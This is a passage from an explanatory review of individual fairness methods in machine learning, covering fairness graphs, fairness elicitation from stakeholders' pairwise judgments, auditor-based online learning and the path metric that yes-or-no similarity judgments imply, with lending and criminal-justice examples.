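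Raising the weight made predictions on both real datasets more consistent with the fairness graph, but overall AUC fell by a few percentage points. AUC improved for the protected group and fell slightly for the other group.

The comparison with rival methods has another weakness. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the rivals the same judgments as extra columns in the training data, with −1 wherever a judgment was missing. But no judgments exist for the people in the test data, so the extra columns could have made the rivals worse by training them to rely on information that is missing at test time.

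### Nobody answered the easier question

The case for replacing the metric depends on people finding yes-or-no questions easier to answer than questions about distance. Lahoti and colleagues never asked an expert a yes-or-no question. They took their judgments from a model for the simulated applicants, from residents' ratings of their own neighbourhoods, and from a commercial algorithm's rankings of the defendants. The abstract nonetheless refers to "human judgments for two real-world datasets", one of which is COMPAS, the dataset of defendants. The experiments test what a computer can do with a fairness graph, but they can't show whether experts would find a graph easier to produce than a set of distances.

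Later studies didn't settle this either. Wang and colleagues' former jurors never compared pairs, and Shah's annotators compared pairs but weren't also asked for distances. A direct test would ask some judges numerical questions and others yes-or-no questions about the same pairs, then repeat the questions a week later to see which group's answers changed more.

The experiments also leave out disagreement among judges. In her doctoral thesis, *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning*, Lahoti (2021) acknowledges that the method assumes consensus and that this needs further work. She expects that without consensus the method would do as poorly as its rivals, but no worse. This seems optimistic, because if the weight is high and many links are wrong, the method pulls together people who differ, which a rival that ignores the graph would not do.

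### Spreading a few judgments further

Even if experts can answer yes or no easily, they will judge only a small fraction of all pairs. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) try to infer the missing judgments from a few known ones. Their data is a network, such as papers that cite each other or products that people buy together, and the task is to predict each node's category. They use a graph neural network, which describes each node using its own features and those of the nodes connected to it.

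FairExpand alternates between two phases. In the first, it trains the neural network to predict categories, with a penalty when nodes known to be similar get different descriptions. The penalty has the same form as Lahoti and colleagues' fairness term. In the second phase, another model uses the new descriptions to predict which other nodes are similar, and adds the most likely links to the similarity graph. The neural network then trains again on the larger graph. In the main experiments, this happened 15 times, with ten new links each time.

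Predicting the links is hard for two reasons. First, a missing link may mean that two nodes are dissimilar or that nobody has compared them, so Salganik and colleagues treat missing links as unknown. Second, with so few known links, the model keeps predicting new ones between nodes that already have some, which leaves the rest of the network without any. The researchers therefore choose 20% of the new links at random. As a result, more than 40% of the nodes in the final similarity graph were not in the original one.

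The experiments used six networks and started from only 20 to 50 similar pairs. No experts were involved here either. The researchers calculated the similarity of every pair from the nodes' features and sampled the starting pairs from those above a threshold. In the table, the first number is the F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The second is bias, where lower is better. It multiplies the squared difference between two nodes' descriptions by their similarity and sums the results over all pairs.

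| Network | No fairness penalty | First phase only | FairExpand | Pairwise Fair Representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 / 32,624 | 0.88 / 8,021 | 0.78 / 2,780 | 0.46 / 21 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 62,277 | 0.85 / 8,982 | 0.81 / 5,712 | 0.39 / 33 |
| Flickr | 0.51 / 10,506 | 0.38 / 906 | 0.42 / 41 | 0.44 / 26 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 / 2,094 | 0.86 / 1,526 | 0.86 / 1,425 | 0.55 / 2 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 360 | 0.85 / 239 | 0.85 / 261 | 0.37 / 0 |
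| Citeseer | 0.76 / 111 | 0.75 / 126 | 0.76 / 77 | 0.24 / 0 |

Pairwise Fair Representations had almost no bias but was very inaccurate on most networks. Salganik and colleagues point out that it ignores the connections between nodes. Although they don't investigate this, the zeros for Cora and Citeseer also look like the collapse that the method's constraint fails to prevent, since these networks have thousands of features and some may barely vary.

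FairExpand reduced bias on all six networks, but the second phase wasn't always worth adding. On Coauthor, the first phase alone removed 75% of the bias and lowered F1 by 0.04. With both phases, FairExpand removed 91% of the bias but lowered F1 by 0.14. On Cora, bias was lower without the second phase.

The researchers rank the methods by a balance score that gives 70% of the weight to keeping the original F1 and 30% to removing bias, so a method that changes nothing gets 0.70. They report that FairExpand has the best score on five of the six networks and is a close second on Flickr. But some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the averages above. For Amazon, they report 0.69 for the first phase alone and 0.73 for FairExpand, while the formula applied to the averages gives 0.90 and 0.88. Averaging over repeated runs could hardly cause a difference this large. Applied to the averages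 for Coauthor and Cora, the formula also puts the first phase alone ahead of FairExpand.

Using the same features to define similarity and to predict categories could also make the results look better than they are. The researchers checked this by using half of the features for each purpose. On Coauthor, FairExpand still cut bias from 27,114 to 4,023, while F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.86.

The random links are a bigger worry for decisions about people. In the Coauthor network, about 7,800 of roughly 60 million training pairs pass the threshold for similarity, so a random link almost always joins two nodes that fall below it. Such a link can still lower the bias score, because the score counts every pair with any similarity and falls whenever the descriptions of such a pair move closer together. In lending, a random link would push the lender to treat two applicants alike when no judge had compared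 them and no model had predicted that they were similar.

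## Can a model be trained directly on people's verdicts about pairs?

A link in a fairness graph makes two people's descriptions more alike, but it doesn't limit how differently the finished classifier may treat them. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) turn people's judgments into such limits and look for the most accurate classifier that respects them, without estimating a metric.

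They argue that people often can't explain their idea of fairness but can recognise fair or unfair treatment in a particular case. They also doubt that researchers should define fairness on their own, and would rather ask the people the decisions affect and experts who know the setting.

### Four answers about a pair

For each pair of people, A and B, a stakeholder chooses one of four answers:

- A and B must get the same outcome.
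- A's outcome must be at least as good as B's.
- B's outcome must be at least as good as A's.
- A and B may get different outcomes, without any restriction.

Jung and colleagues give an example from the 2018 US Open tennis final, in which the umpire penalised Serena Williams for a verbal exchange. Another player, James Blake, tweeted that he had said worse without a penalty, and that the umpire should at least have given her the kind of warning he had once received. Blake wanted Williams to be treated no worse than he was, but didn't object to her being treated better. A similarity metric can't express this, because the Lipschitz condition limits the difference in treatment in both directions.

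A demand that two people get the same outcome amounts to two ordered rules, one in each direction, so any set of answers can be written as a list of ordered rules. None of these rules requires the classifier to treat two people differently or specifies which outcome anyone should get. Jung and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they see fairness as equality between people and leave accurate prediction to the learning algorithm. They retell a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that the police at a Columbia University protest had treated him unjustly but not unfairly, since they hit him without provocation but did the same to everyone else.

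The answers don't have to be consistent or fit any metric. Suppose a stakeholder wants A treated at least as well as B, B at least as well as C, and C at least as well as A. Obeying all three rules exactly means giving all three people the same chance. If one stakeholder thinks A deserves at least as much as B and another thinks the reverse, obeying both means treating A and B alike, which neither asked for. Contradictory answers never make the problem unsolvable, but they push the classifier towards treating everyone the same.

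### How much violation to allow

A classifier that obeyed every rule exactly could be very inaccurate, so Jung and colleagues relax the rules in two ways. Both relaxations concern people's chances of a good outcome, as the Lipschitz condition does.

The tolerance, γ, is the largest difference in chances that doesn't count as a violation. Suppose Blake avoids a penalty 80% of the time and Williams 50% of the time. If γ is 0.1, the gap of 0.3 exceeds it by 0.2, which breaks the rule that Williams must do at least as well as Blake.

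The budget, η, limits the average excess over all the ordered pairs in the questionnaire. Each excess counts in proportion to the share of stakeholders who want the rule. For example, half the stakeholders think Williams should do at least as well as Blake, and 70% think she should do at least as well as John McEnroe, who avoids a penalty 90% of the time. Three players form six ordered pairs, and nobody wants any other rule. With γ at 0, the average is

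(0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4)/6 = 0.43/6 ≈ 0.072,

which is just over a budget of 0.07. Raising γ to 0.1 reduces the two excesses to 0.2 and 0.3, and the average to 0.052, which is within the budget.

The budget protects individuals less than the tolerance does, because it only limits an average. If the questionnaire also covered a fourth player and nobody wanted a rule about him, there would be 12 ordered pairs and the average would fall from 0.072 to 0.036. The umpire would be within the budget without treating Williams any better. Setting η to 0 removes this problem, because the tolerance then applies to every rule that at least one stakeholder wants.

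### Training as a game

To find the most accurate classifier within these limits, Jung and colleagues set up a repeated game between a learner, which tries to make few errors, and an opponent, which penalizes the learner for violations. In each round, the opponent sets a penalty for every ordered rule, raising it if the learner's last classifier broke the rule by more than the allowed amount and lowering it otherwise. The learner then chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties. The opponent also sets a penalty for using up the budget η, and the learner decides which rules are worth breaking given that penalty.

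Suppose the training data contains ten loan applicants, so each error adds 0.1 to the learner's loss. Gina repaid her loan and Hal defaulted, but a stakeholder wants them treated the same. Let γ and η be 0, and suppose the learner can change its decisions about these two without affecting the others. At first it approves Gina and refuses Hal, which is accurate but breaks the rule that Hal must do at least as well as Gina. The opponent raises the penalty weight on that rule to λ. Approving Gina now adds λ to the loss, while refusing her adds 0.1. Approving Hal adds 0.1 − λ, while refusing him adds nothing.

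Once λ passes 0.1, the learner's best choice is to refuse Gina and approve Hal. This breaks the opposite rule, so the opponent changes the penalties again and the learner switches back. The final system picks one of the learner's classifiers at random. If the learner makes each choice in half the rounds, Gina and Hal both have a 50% chance of a loan, and the system makes an average of one error per ten applicants. With γ at 0.2, their chances could be 60% and 40%, and the average would fall to 0.8 errors.

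In each round, the learner solves an ordinary classification problem in which some errors count more than others, so existing software can be used. Jung and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the system's error gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable within the limits on violations, while the violations exceed those limits only slightly. They also prove that both results hold approximately for new people from the same population.

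The proof assumes that the learner finds the best classifier in every round. This is computationally hard in the worst case, even for simple linear classifiers, so the experiments use a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find it. With 5,829 people, the theorem guarantees an error within two percentage points of the lowest and an extra violation below 0.05 only after about 200 million rounds. In the experiments, the algorithm settled down after about 1,000.

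### What 43 students asked for

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 43 undergraduates. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data. The students were shown each defendant's sex, age, race, criminal history and severity of charge, but not whether the defendant was arrested again. The researchers gave no guidance on fairness. Students could ignore race, for example, or give less weight to the criminal records of minorities if they thought the police targeted minorities.

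The students said only whether the two defendants should be treated equally, rather than choosing among the four answers, so the study can't show how well people would use the ordered rules. Jung and colleagues probably added those rules later, because their earlier abstract already mentions the study but describes only judgments of equal treatment.

For each student, the researchers trained classifiers to predict new arrests, constrained by that student's judgments. They set η to 0 and varied γ. They measured errors on the same 5,829 records they used for training, so the classifiers might do worse on new defendants.

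Without fairness constraints, the best classifier was wrong 32% of the time. For some students, the researchers could greatly reduce unfairness with a slight increase in errors. For others, every reduction in γ added many errors, and the worst error was 50%. This figure seems too high, because only 46% of the defendants were arrested again. Predicting no new arrest for anyone satisfies every student's judgments and is wrong 46% of the time. Either the 50% is rounded or the heuristic missed a better classifier.

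Students who asked for equal treatment of more pairs tended to get less accurate classifiers. With γ at 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints and the error was 0.69, so the number of constraints accounts for only about half the variation in error. Among students who chose about 16 pairs, the error varied by nearly eight percentage points.

The error correlated less strongly, at 0.49, with the number of pairs in which only one defendant was arrested again, even though treating such a pair alike forces a mistake. The type of classifier may explain this. If the classifier could change its predictions for individual defendants, 50 pairs would add at most 50 errors among 5,829 people, or less than one percentage point. But to treat a few pairs alike, a linear classifier has to change how it weighs age or past offences for everyone.

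The students produced 1,432 constraints in total. If each one represents a pair, they asked for equal treatment in two-thirds of their 2,150 answers. Jung and colleagues pooled the constraints, set γ to 0 and varied η instead. They could match the accuracy of the unconstrained classifier with an average violation of about 25%, and they take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the difficulty. This makes sense for a deterministic classifier, which either satisfies an equal-treatment constraint or violates it completely. But the learning algorithm determines which constraints are violated, and it is likely to violate the ones that would change its predictions most if satisfied.

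The students' judgments were also somewhat related to group fairness. Lower values of γ tended to come with a smaller gap between the false positive rates of black and white defendants, but the relationship was much weaker for other racial groups. Jung and colleagues point out that the students weren't stakeholders, and suggest repeating the study with people who are, such as prison inmates.

### A tolerance that people choose

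Jung and colleagues chose the values of γ themselves. Shah set the tolerance from respondents' answers about acceptable gaps in risk scores. The median gap that respondents accepted half the time was 0.039 among black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents.

Shah then trained risk models with a penalty for exceeding these tolerances and compared them with models trained at a tolerance of 0.10. When the same tolerance applied to all similar pairs within a group, the stricter training cut the violation rate from 31% to 16% and accuracy from 67.9% to 67.8%. When the allowed gap grew with distance, the violation rate fell from 22% to 3% and accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. These models measured similarity on a different set of features from the one the annotators judged, so the results are better evidence of how much accuracy is lost by enforcing a numerical tolerance than by following people's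 judgments.

Shah also tried moving every score closer to 0.5. If all distances from 0.5 shrink to a tenth, scores of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.53 and 0.48. The violation rate fell from 22% to zero. Accuracy stayed at 68.1% because every score remained on the same side of 0.5. But the scores became much less informative, and a judge who detains everyone above 0.5 would still make the same decisions. Shrinking the scores this way wouldn't work in the framework of Jung and colleagues, where γ limits the difference in people's chances of the actual outcome.

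### Learning from complaints

A questionnaire requires someone to choose the pairs in advance. Another option is to let the system make decisions while a regulator watches for unfair ones. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't describe a metric.

In each round, a few applicants arrive and the lender sets each one's chance of a loan. The regulator sees these chances and reports every pair whose chances differ by more than the distance between the two applicants. He never reveals that distance or the size of the violation. The lender also sees the profit from the applicant it selects, which helps it predict profits in later rounds.

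The lender can learn from both the regulator's complaints and its silence. Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.2 and the lender's estimate is 0.5. If the lender sets their chances 0.5 apart, the regulator complains, so the estimate was too high. The lender tries 0.25 and gets another complaint, then 0.125 and gets none. The distance must be between 0.125 and 0.25. But silence shows that an estimate isn't too high only if the lender has used the whole gap the estimate allows. If the estimate is 0.125 and the lender sets the chances only 0.05 apart, silence doesn't show whether 0.125 is too high.

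New applicants arrive in every round, so the lender must apply what it learns about one pair to others. Gillen and colleagues therefore assume that the regulator's hidden metric is a Mahalanobis distance. Each complaint then helps narrow down the feature weights. A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer called this assumption "possibly reasonable" but noted that the theory needs strong assumptions, including a linear model of the lender's profits.

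Gillen and colleagues prove limits on both unfairness and lost profit. With k applicants per round and m features, the number of rounds with a violation larger than ε is at most a constant times

k²m² log(m/ε).

This doesn't grow with the number of rounds, T, but it can be very large. With ten applicants, 20 features and an ε of 0.05, it is about 240,000 rounds times the constant. Lost profit, or regret, is the difference between the lender's expected profit and that of a lender who knew the metric and the expected profits from the start and was always fair. For large T, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

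The fairness rule applies only within a round. If the lender refuses an applicant on Monday and approves someone just like her on Tuesday, it hasn't broken the rule. Gillen and colleagues want the lender to be free to improve, and they note that no algorithm could guarantee both results if the rule also applied between rounds.

### Auditors without a metric

Finding every violation is a lot of work for a regulator, since even ten applicants form 45 pairs. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) requires an auditor to name only one unfairly treated pair per round, if there is one. It also drops the assumption of a Mahalanobis metric. The auditor still has a distance in mind for each pair, but the distances only have to be symmetric and nonnegative, and they may change from round to round. The auditor reports a pair only if the gap between the two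 applicants' chances exceeds their distance by more than a fixed margin.

Their method turns a complaint into extra training data. If the auditor says that the lender favoured Gina over Hal, the method adds many copies of Gina labelled as defaulting and equally many copies of Hal labelled as repaying. An ordinary learning algorithm will then tend to lower Gina's chance and raise Hal's. The lender doesn't need to know the distance between Gina and Hal or work out a metric.

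With N candidate classifiers, k people per round and C copies of each person in a reported pair, one version of the method limits the number of rounds with a reportable violation to

(C + k)√(T ln N).

The same limit applies to the number of extra errors compared with the most accurate classifier that is fair in every round. That classifier must meet a stricter margin than the auditor's, and C depends on the difference between the two. With ten people per round and a difference of 0.1, C is 110. If there are 1,000 candidate classifiers, the limit is about 315,000 violations in a million rounds, or 32%. In 100 million rounds, it is 3%. Below about 100,000 rounds, the limit is higher than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

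The limit on violations also needs an assumption missing from the original paper. In the corrected version of January 2022, Bechavod and colleagues explain that the learner may do better than any consistently fair classifier in rounds without violations. These gains could offset violations in other rounds, so a good total would not prove that violations are rare. They therefore assume that at least one consistently fair classifier is as accurate as the learner in the rounds without violations. They consider this plausible if each round contains many people from the same population. The limit on extra errors doesn't depend on this assumption.

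A later paper, *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022), adds more auditors, and the panel reports a violation when a chosen share of its members object. The paper also makes the lending problem more realistic, since the lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them.

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any way of combining the auditors' views in which an additional objection can't cancel a complaint, such as majority voting. Suppose five auditors put two applicants at distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Ignoring the margin, a majority objects as soon as the gap between the applicants' chances exceeds 0.3, so the panel acts like its middle member. For another pair, a different auditor may be in the middle. Bechavod uses this kind of equivalence to extend the results for single auditors to panels.

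The number of violations over T rounds now grows in proportion to T^(3/4), or T^(5/6) if the lender sees outcomes only for people it accepts. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 or 100,000 violations in a million rounds. The new algorithms also need far less computation than earlier ones, which had to solve T optimisation problems in each round.

These results are all mathematical, and they assume that auditors can see people's chances. A real regulator who saw only which applicants got loans couldn't tell whether Gina and Hal had equal chances and different luck.

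When judgments change, a lender may also have to keep earlier promises. Shah calculates how far existing scores must move in such cases. Suppose four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and neighbours on this list may differ by at most 1/3. New judgments reduce the limit to 1/6 for the first two people and for the last two. Moving each score by 1/12 is enough to meet the new limits, but it widens the gap between the middle two people to 1/2, which exceeds their old limit of 1/3. To meet both sets of limits, some scores have to move by 1/6, twice as far.

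### Which comments deserve the same label?

The largest test with human judgments comes from content moderation. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers which pairs of online comments a toxicity classifier should treat alike. The second comment in each pair was a version of the first that mentioned a different demographic group.

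Automatic word replacement can produce misleading pairs. For example, replacing "old" with "gay" in a comment that calls a film old turns a harmless comment into an insult, so the two comments shouldn't get the same label. Word lists also miss many ways of referring to a group. The researchers therefore also used a language model trained to remove references to one group and fill in references to another (style transfer), and asked GPT-3 to rewrite the comments.

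The main survey covered 720 pairs, 240 from each method. They swapped men and women, Christians and Muslims, or black and white people. Nine workers judged each pair:

| Method | Answers in favour of equal treatment | Pairs with a majority in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

The majority votes make the workers look more united than they were. About one in seven individual answers opposed equal treatment, but a majority of workers opposed it for only 2.5% to 6.3% of pairs.

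Agreement was lower in a second set of 500 random pairs, which covered more groups. Five annotators per pair predicted what an American would consider fair, and a majority favoured equal treatment for 78.8% of pairs. They often rejected equal treatment when the name of a religious group replaced a word like "boys", because the new version could sound mocking.

Dorner and colleagues then trained a model to predict these judgments from 5,490 labelled pairs, most of which only one worker had judged. To check for mistakes, they collected two more answers for each of 500 pairs that both the worker and the model had marked as deserving equal treatment. They chose the pairs about which the model was least certain. For 47% of them, the majority disagreed with the first worker. A single worker's yes can therefore be unreliable, though these pairs were unusually doubtful.

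Even after the corrections, the model wasn't very good at recognising pairs that didn't deserve equal treatment. At its best setting, it found 47% of them and correctly accepted 87% of the pairs that did deserve it. Its overall accuracy was 78.3%, slightly below the 78.8% it could have achieved by always answering yes.

Finally, the researchers trained toxicity classifiers with a penalty for treating paired comments differently. To measure fairness, they took the test pairs that a majority of annotators thought should get the same label and calculated the share that did. Balanced accuracy gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight.

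| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Word replacement, 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Word replacement, longer list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| All three methods | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| All three methods, filtered by the learned model | 85.9% | 97.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came from pairs that a computer had generated and no human had checked. Filtering out the pairs that the model predicted people would reject made no clear difference, probably because most of the generated pairs were already suitable. Filtering seemed more useful when the researchers added 10,000 bad pairs, each combining a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. Balanced accuracy was then 71.1% without filtering and 79.3% with it, although the first figure is uncertain by about 17 points.

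## What changes in the guarantee when similarity is yes or no?

The original definition limits how differently the lender may treat any two applicants. The limit is 0 for two applicants who are just alike and grows with the distance between them. With yes-or-no judgments, one fixed limit, the tolerance γ, applies to every pair the judge called similar, and other pairs have no direct limit. If the judge sorts people into classes, the limit applies only between members of the same class.

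People who are exactly alike can lose protection when yes-or-no judgments replace the metric. At distance 0, the metric requires identical chances, while a yes-or-no rule with a tolerance of 0.1 lets the lender give them chances that differ by ten percentage points. In *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, Xu and Strohmer (2024) see this as the key difference between the metric's Lipschitz condition and a threshold rule, which requires outcomes to differ by less than δ for people less than ε apart. The threshold rule allows equally qualified people from different groups to get different outcomes.

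### The same three applicants

The example with applicants A, B and C shows how much one yes-or-no answer can matter. The lender loses 1 if it refuses A, 1 if it refuses B, and 3 if it lends to C. The first row below uses the metric, with distances of 0.1 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. The other rows replace the metric with judgments, using a tolerance of 0.1 unless the rule requires exact equality. These figures are calculated from the definitions and are not results from any of the papers.

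| Rule | p(A) | p(B) | p(C) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Only A and B similar | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B similar, B and C similar | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| All three pairs similar | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| A and B equal, B and C equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If the judge calls only A and B similar, the lender can do what it originally wanted. C loses all her protection, although her chance was already 0 under the metric. If lending to C costs 1.5 instead of 3, the metric gives her a 60% chance, because the lender can favour A and B only by raising her chance too. With only A and B linked, her chance drops to 0. If the judge also links B and C, the best probabilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, so that one judgment raises C's chance from 0 to 80%.

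With yes-or-no judgments, the guarantee depends heavily on the cut-off between "similar" and "not similar". Suppose two judges agree that B and C are about 0.3 apart, but one calls applicants similar up to a distance of 0.25 and the other up to 0.35. Under the original costs, the lender loses nothing with the first judge and 1.7 with the second. Under the metric, moving B and C slightly closer together would change the loss only slightly.

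*Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) requires a classifier to give similar people exactly the same labels. It notes that a classifier that is fair for one set of similar pairs is also fair for any smaller set. Adding pairs therefore never makes the lender's task easier, so a lender that helps to choose the cut-off has a reason to prefer one that counts fewer pairs as similar.

Zhao and Ng discuss the choice of cut-off for graphs built from people's features. A cut-off that is too low leaves many people without neighbours, while one that is too high connects people who aren't meaningfully similar. Their fairness score compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of her own and her neighbours' predictions, so someone without neighbours always gets a perfect score. With only A and B linked, the refused applicant C would appear to be treated perfectly fairly. Zhao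 and Ng therefore report separately how many people have neighbours. They also warn that differences can cancel out. A person with a predicted chance of 50% gets a perfect score if she has two equally similar neighbours, one at 10% and one at 90%.

### Is it a mistake to limit dissimilar pairs?

Some researchers deliberately drop comparisons like the one between B and C, even though doing so looks like a defect. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2021) argues that the Lipschitz condition reduces accuracy so much because it also restricts how differently a system may treat dissimilar people. The paper keeps only the requirement that similar people get similar outcomes. In its example, a model shows an advertisement for a Python programming job to Charlie and Dave but not to Alice, who also knows Python. Comparing these three reveals the mistake,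 regardless of how the model treats candidates who don't know Python.

Their method adjusts a finished model's scores using a graph, which can come from a metric with a cut-off or directly from an annotator's yes-or-no answers. The method minimises the squared changes to the scores plus λ times the squared differences between linked people's scores. If A, B and C start with scores of 1, 1 and 0, and λ is 1, a link between only A and B leaves the scores unchanged. Adding a link between B and C changes them to 0.875, 0.75 and 0.375.

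C gains here, whereas the lender in the table responded to the same links by cutting A's and B's chances. The basic version of the method keeps the total of the scores constant, so C receives whatever A and B lose. But B and C are still 0.375 apart. A link creates a penalty, and how close it brings two people depends on λ and everyone's original scores, so C can't know her limit in advance.

Petersen and colleagues also define a local version of the Lipschitz condition, which keeps the metric's numbers for pairs within a chosen distance of each other and drops the rest. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes this kind of rule as a compromise between fairness and efficiency. But dropping limits doesn't always change the result. With a cut-off of 0.3, the limit between A and C no longer applies, but their limits with B still keep them within 0.4 of each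 other, so the lender's best choice and its loss of 1.3 stay the same. Dropping the limit on a distant pair gives the lender more freedom only if no chain of closer pairs connects the two people, or if the distances along every such chain add up to more than the old limit. For example, if B were 0.3 from both A and C, then A and C could differ by 0.6 instead of 0.4.

### Chains of similar people

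With yes-or-no judgments, if the judge calls x similar to y and y similar to z, the chances of x and z can differ by at most 2γ. If the shortest chain of similar pairs between two people has k links, their chances can differ by at most kγ.

A fairness graph therefore implies a metric. The distance between two people is γ times the number of links in the shortest chain between them, capped at 1, or 1 if no chain exists. A classifier that keeps the predictions for every linked pair within γ of each other satisfies the Lipschitz condition for this metric, because the difference between any two people's predictions is at most the sum of the differences along a chain between them. The converse also holds, because the distance between linked people is at most γ. The judge's answers and the tolerance together determine a distance for every pair, so the judge never has to state a number.

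Jung and colleagues allow inconsistent answers, but the answers still combine. If a stakeholder wants x treated like y and y treated like z, then x's and z's chances can differ by at most 2γ, even if the stakeholder says that x and z may get different outcomes. Rules that run in one direction limit the gap only in that direction. If y must do at least as well as x, and z at least as well as y, then z's chance can be at most 2γ below x's but any amount above it. These limits don't hold if the lender has a budget η for violations, which allows a large gap within any single pair.

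The path metric may be very different from what the judge had in mind. Suppose a judge calls two applicants similar if their credit scores are up to five points apart, and there are applicants at every fifth score from 300 to 850. If γ is 0.1, ten links allow the largest possible difference in treatment, so an applicant with a score of 700 has no guarantee of being treated similarly to one with 750. If the distance were the difference in scores divided by 550, the limit for these two applicants would be 0.09, and the limit for applicants five points apart would be 0.009 instead of 0.1. The links could reproduce that metric only if γ were 0.009, so whoever chooses γ is setting the scale of a metric.

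Exact equality has the opposite problem. With γ at 0, every chain has length 0, so the lender has to treat all applicants with scores from 300 to 850 the same, even though the judge never said that the two ends were alike. This can happen after few answers. If 1,000 yes answers fall on random pairs among 1,000 applicants, a standard result about random networks implies that about 800 applicants will usually end up in one connected group, even though the answers cover only 0.2% of the pairs. Real judges say yes to people who resemble each other, so the links would form tighter clusters and spread more slowly, but a few mistaken links could still join clusters that should be separate.

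A person's protection also depends on who else is in the graph. In the version with two links, A and C can't differ by more than 0.2 because both are similar to B. If B withdraws her application and the judge hasn't linked A and C directly, they no longer have a limit. Under the metric, their limit stays at 0.4.

### Borders between classes

When similarity means belonging to the same class, a chain of similar pairs can't leave the class. If x is in the same class as y, and y is in the same class as z, then x and z are in the same class. So even a rule that similar people must be treated exactly alike doesn't require equal treatment across classes. But the guarantee also doesn't limit how differently two nearly identical people are treated if a class border falls between them.

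Suppose a judge sorts borrowers into five classes by their chance of repaying, with borders at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Borrowers with chances of 0.59 and 0.61 are in different classes, so the lender may approve one and refuse the other even though they are only 0.02 apart. Borrowers with chances of 0.41 and 0.59 are 0.18 apart but in the same class, so they must get the same treatment if the rule is exact. If borrowers' chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, 16% of borrowers are within 0.02 of a border.

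Yes-or-no similarity allows fixed thresholds again, which the Lipschitz condition rules out when applicants fall close to them on both sides. A lender can put a threshold at the border between two classes and satisfy the fairness rule without randomness. Some applicants benefit because their result no longer depends on a lottery. But the people who draw the border then decide the outcome for the borrower at 0.59.

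Smaller classes reduce the differences that the rule ignores within a class, but they create more borders, each with its own cliff, and when every person has her own class the rule protects no one. A judge could instead use overlapping classes, adding a second set with borders at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The borrowers at 0.59 and 0.61 would then share a class. However, the overlaps also create chains from the bottom to the top, so requiring exactly equal treatment within each class would again require the same treatment for everyone. Only a tolerance allows both gradual change and different outcomes, and it brings back the path metric.

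### How far apart can two groups end up?

The limits on pairs also determine how differently a fair lender may treat whole groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the metric obeys the triangle inequality and no distance exceeds 1, the largest gap an individually fair classifier can create between two groups' average chances is exactly the Earthmover distance between the groups.

The first half of the proof matches each member of one group with a member of the other, using fractions of people if the groups differ in size. A fair classifier gives the two people in each pair chances that differ by no more than the distance between them, so the group averages differ by no more than the average distance across pairs. The matching with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit, and that average is the Earthmover distance. The second half uses the duality theorem of linear programming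 to show that some fair classifier reaches this limit.

For example, suppose two borrowers from group S have repayment chances of 0.5 and 0.6, two from group T have 0.7 and 0.9, and distance is the difference between these chances. Matching 0.5 with 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.9 gives distances of 0.2 and 0.3. The average is 0.25, the lowest any matching gives. A lender that approves each borrower with a probability equal to her repayment chance satisfies the Lipschitz condition, and its average approval rates are 0.55 and 0.80, 0.25 apart. The theorem gives the worst case, so another lender that satisfies the condition may have a smaller gap.

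The path metric obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1, so the theorem also applies to fairness graphs. In the Earthmover distance, moving one person's share of probability to another person adds that share times the path distance between them, which is γ for each link, up to 1, or 1 if no chain exists. If a judge compares people only within their own groups, no chain connects the groups and the Earthmover distance between them is 1. The lender can then approve all of T and refuse all of S without breaking any rule. Only comparisons across groups limit the gap between the groups, and Lahoti and colleagues think those comparisons may be infeasible for human judges.

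Later work uses the same distance to study other questions. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) links it to accuracy parity, which requires a predictor to be about equally accurate for each group. If the groups have similar features and the predictor satisfies a Lipschitz condition, its accuracy should be similar across them. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a test in which Zhou used census data to examine how a method that pushes distant groups towards parity affects individual fairness. Individual fairness was more likely to worsen when the groups differed in their averages than when they differed in their spread.

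### When the groups are far apart

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which individual fairness does little for a minority. In a population of 1,000, 100 people belong to S and 900 to T. The metric divides everyone into a low-credit cluster, with 90 people from each group (90% of S and 10% of T), and a high-credit cluster, with the other 10 from S and 810 from T. Members of the same cluster are very close to each other and very far from the other cluster. Treating these distances as 0 and 1 simplifies the arithmetic.

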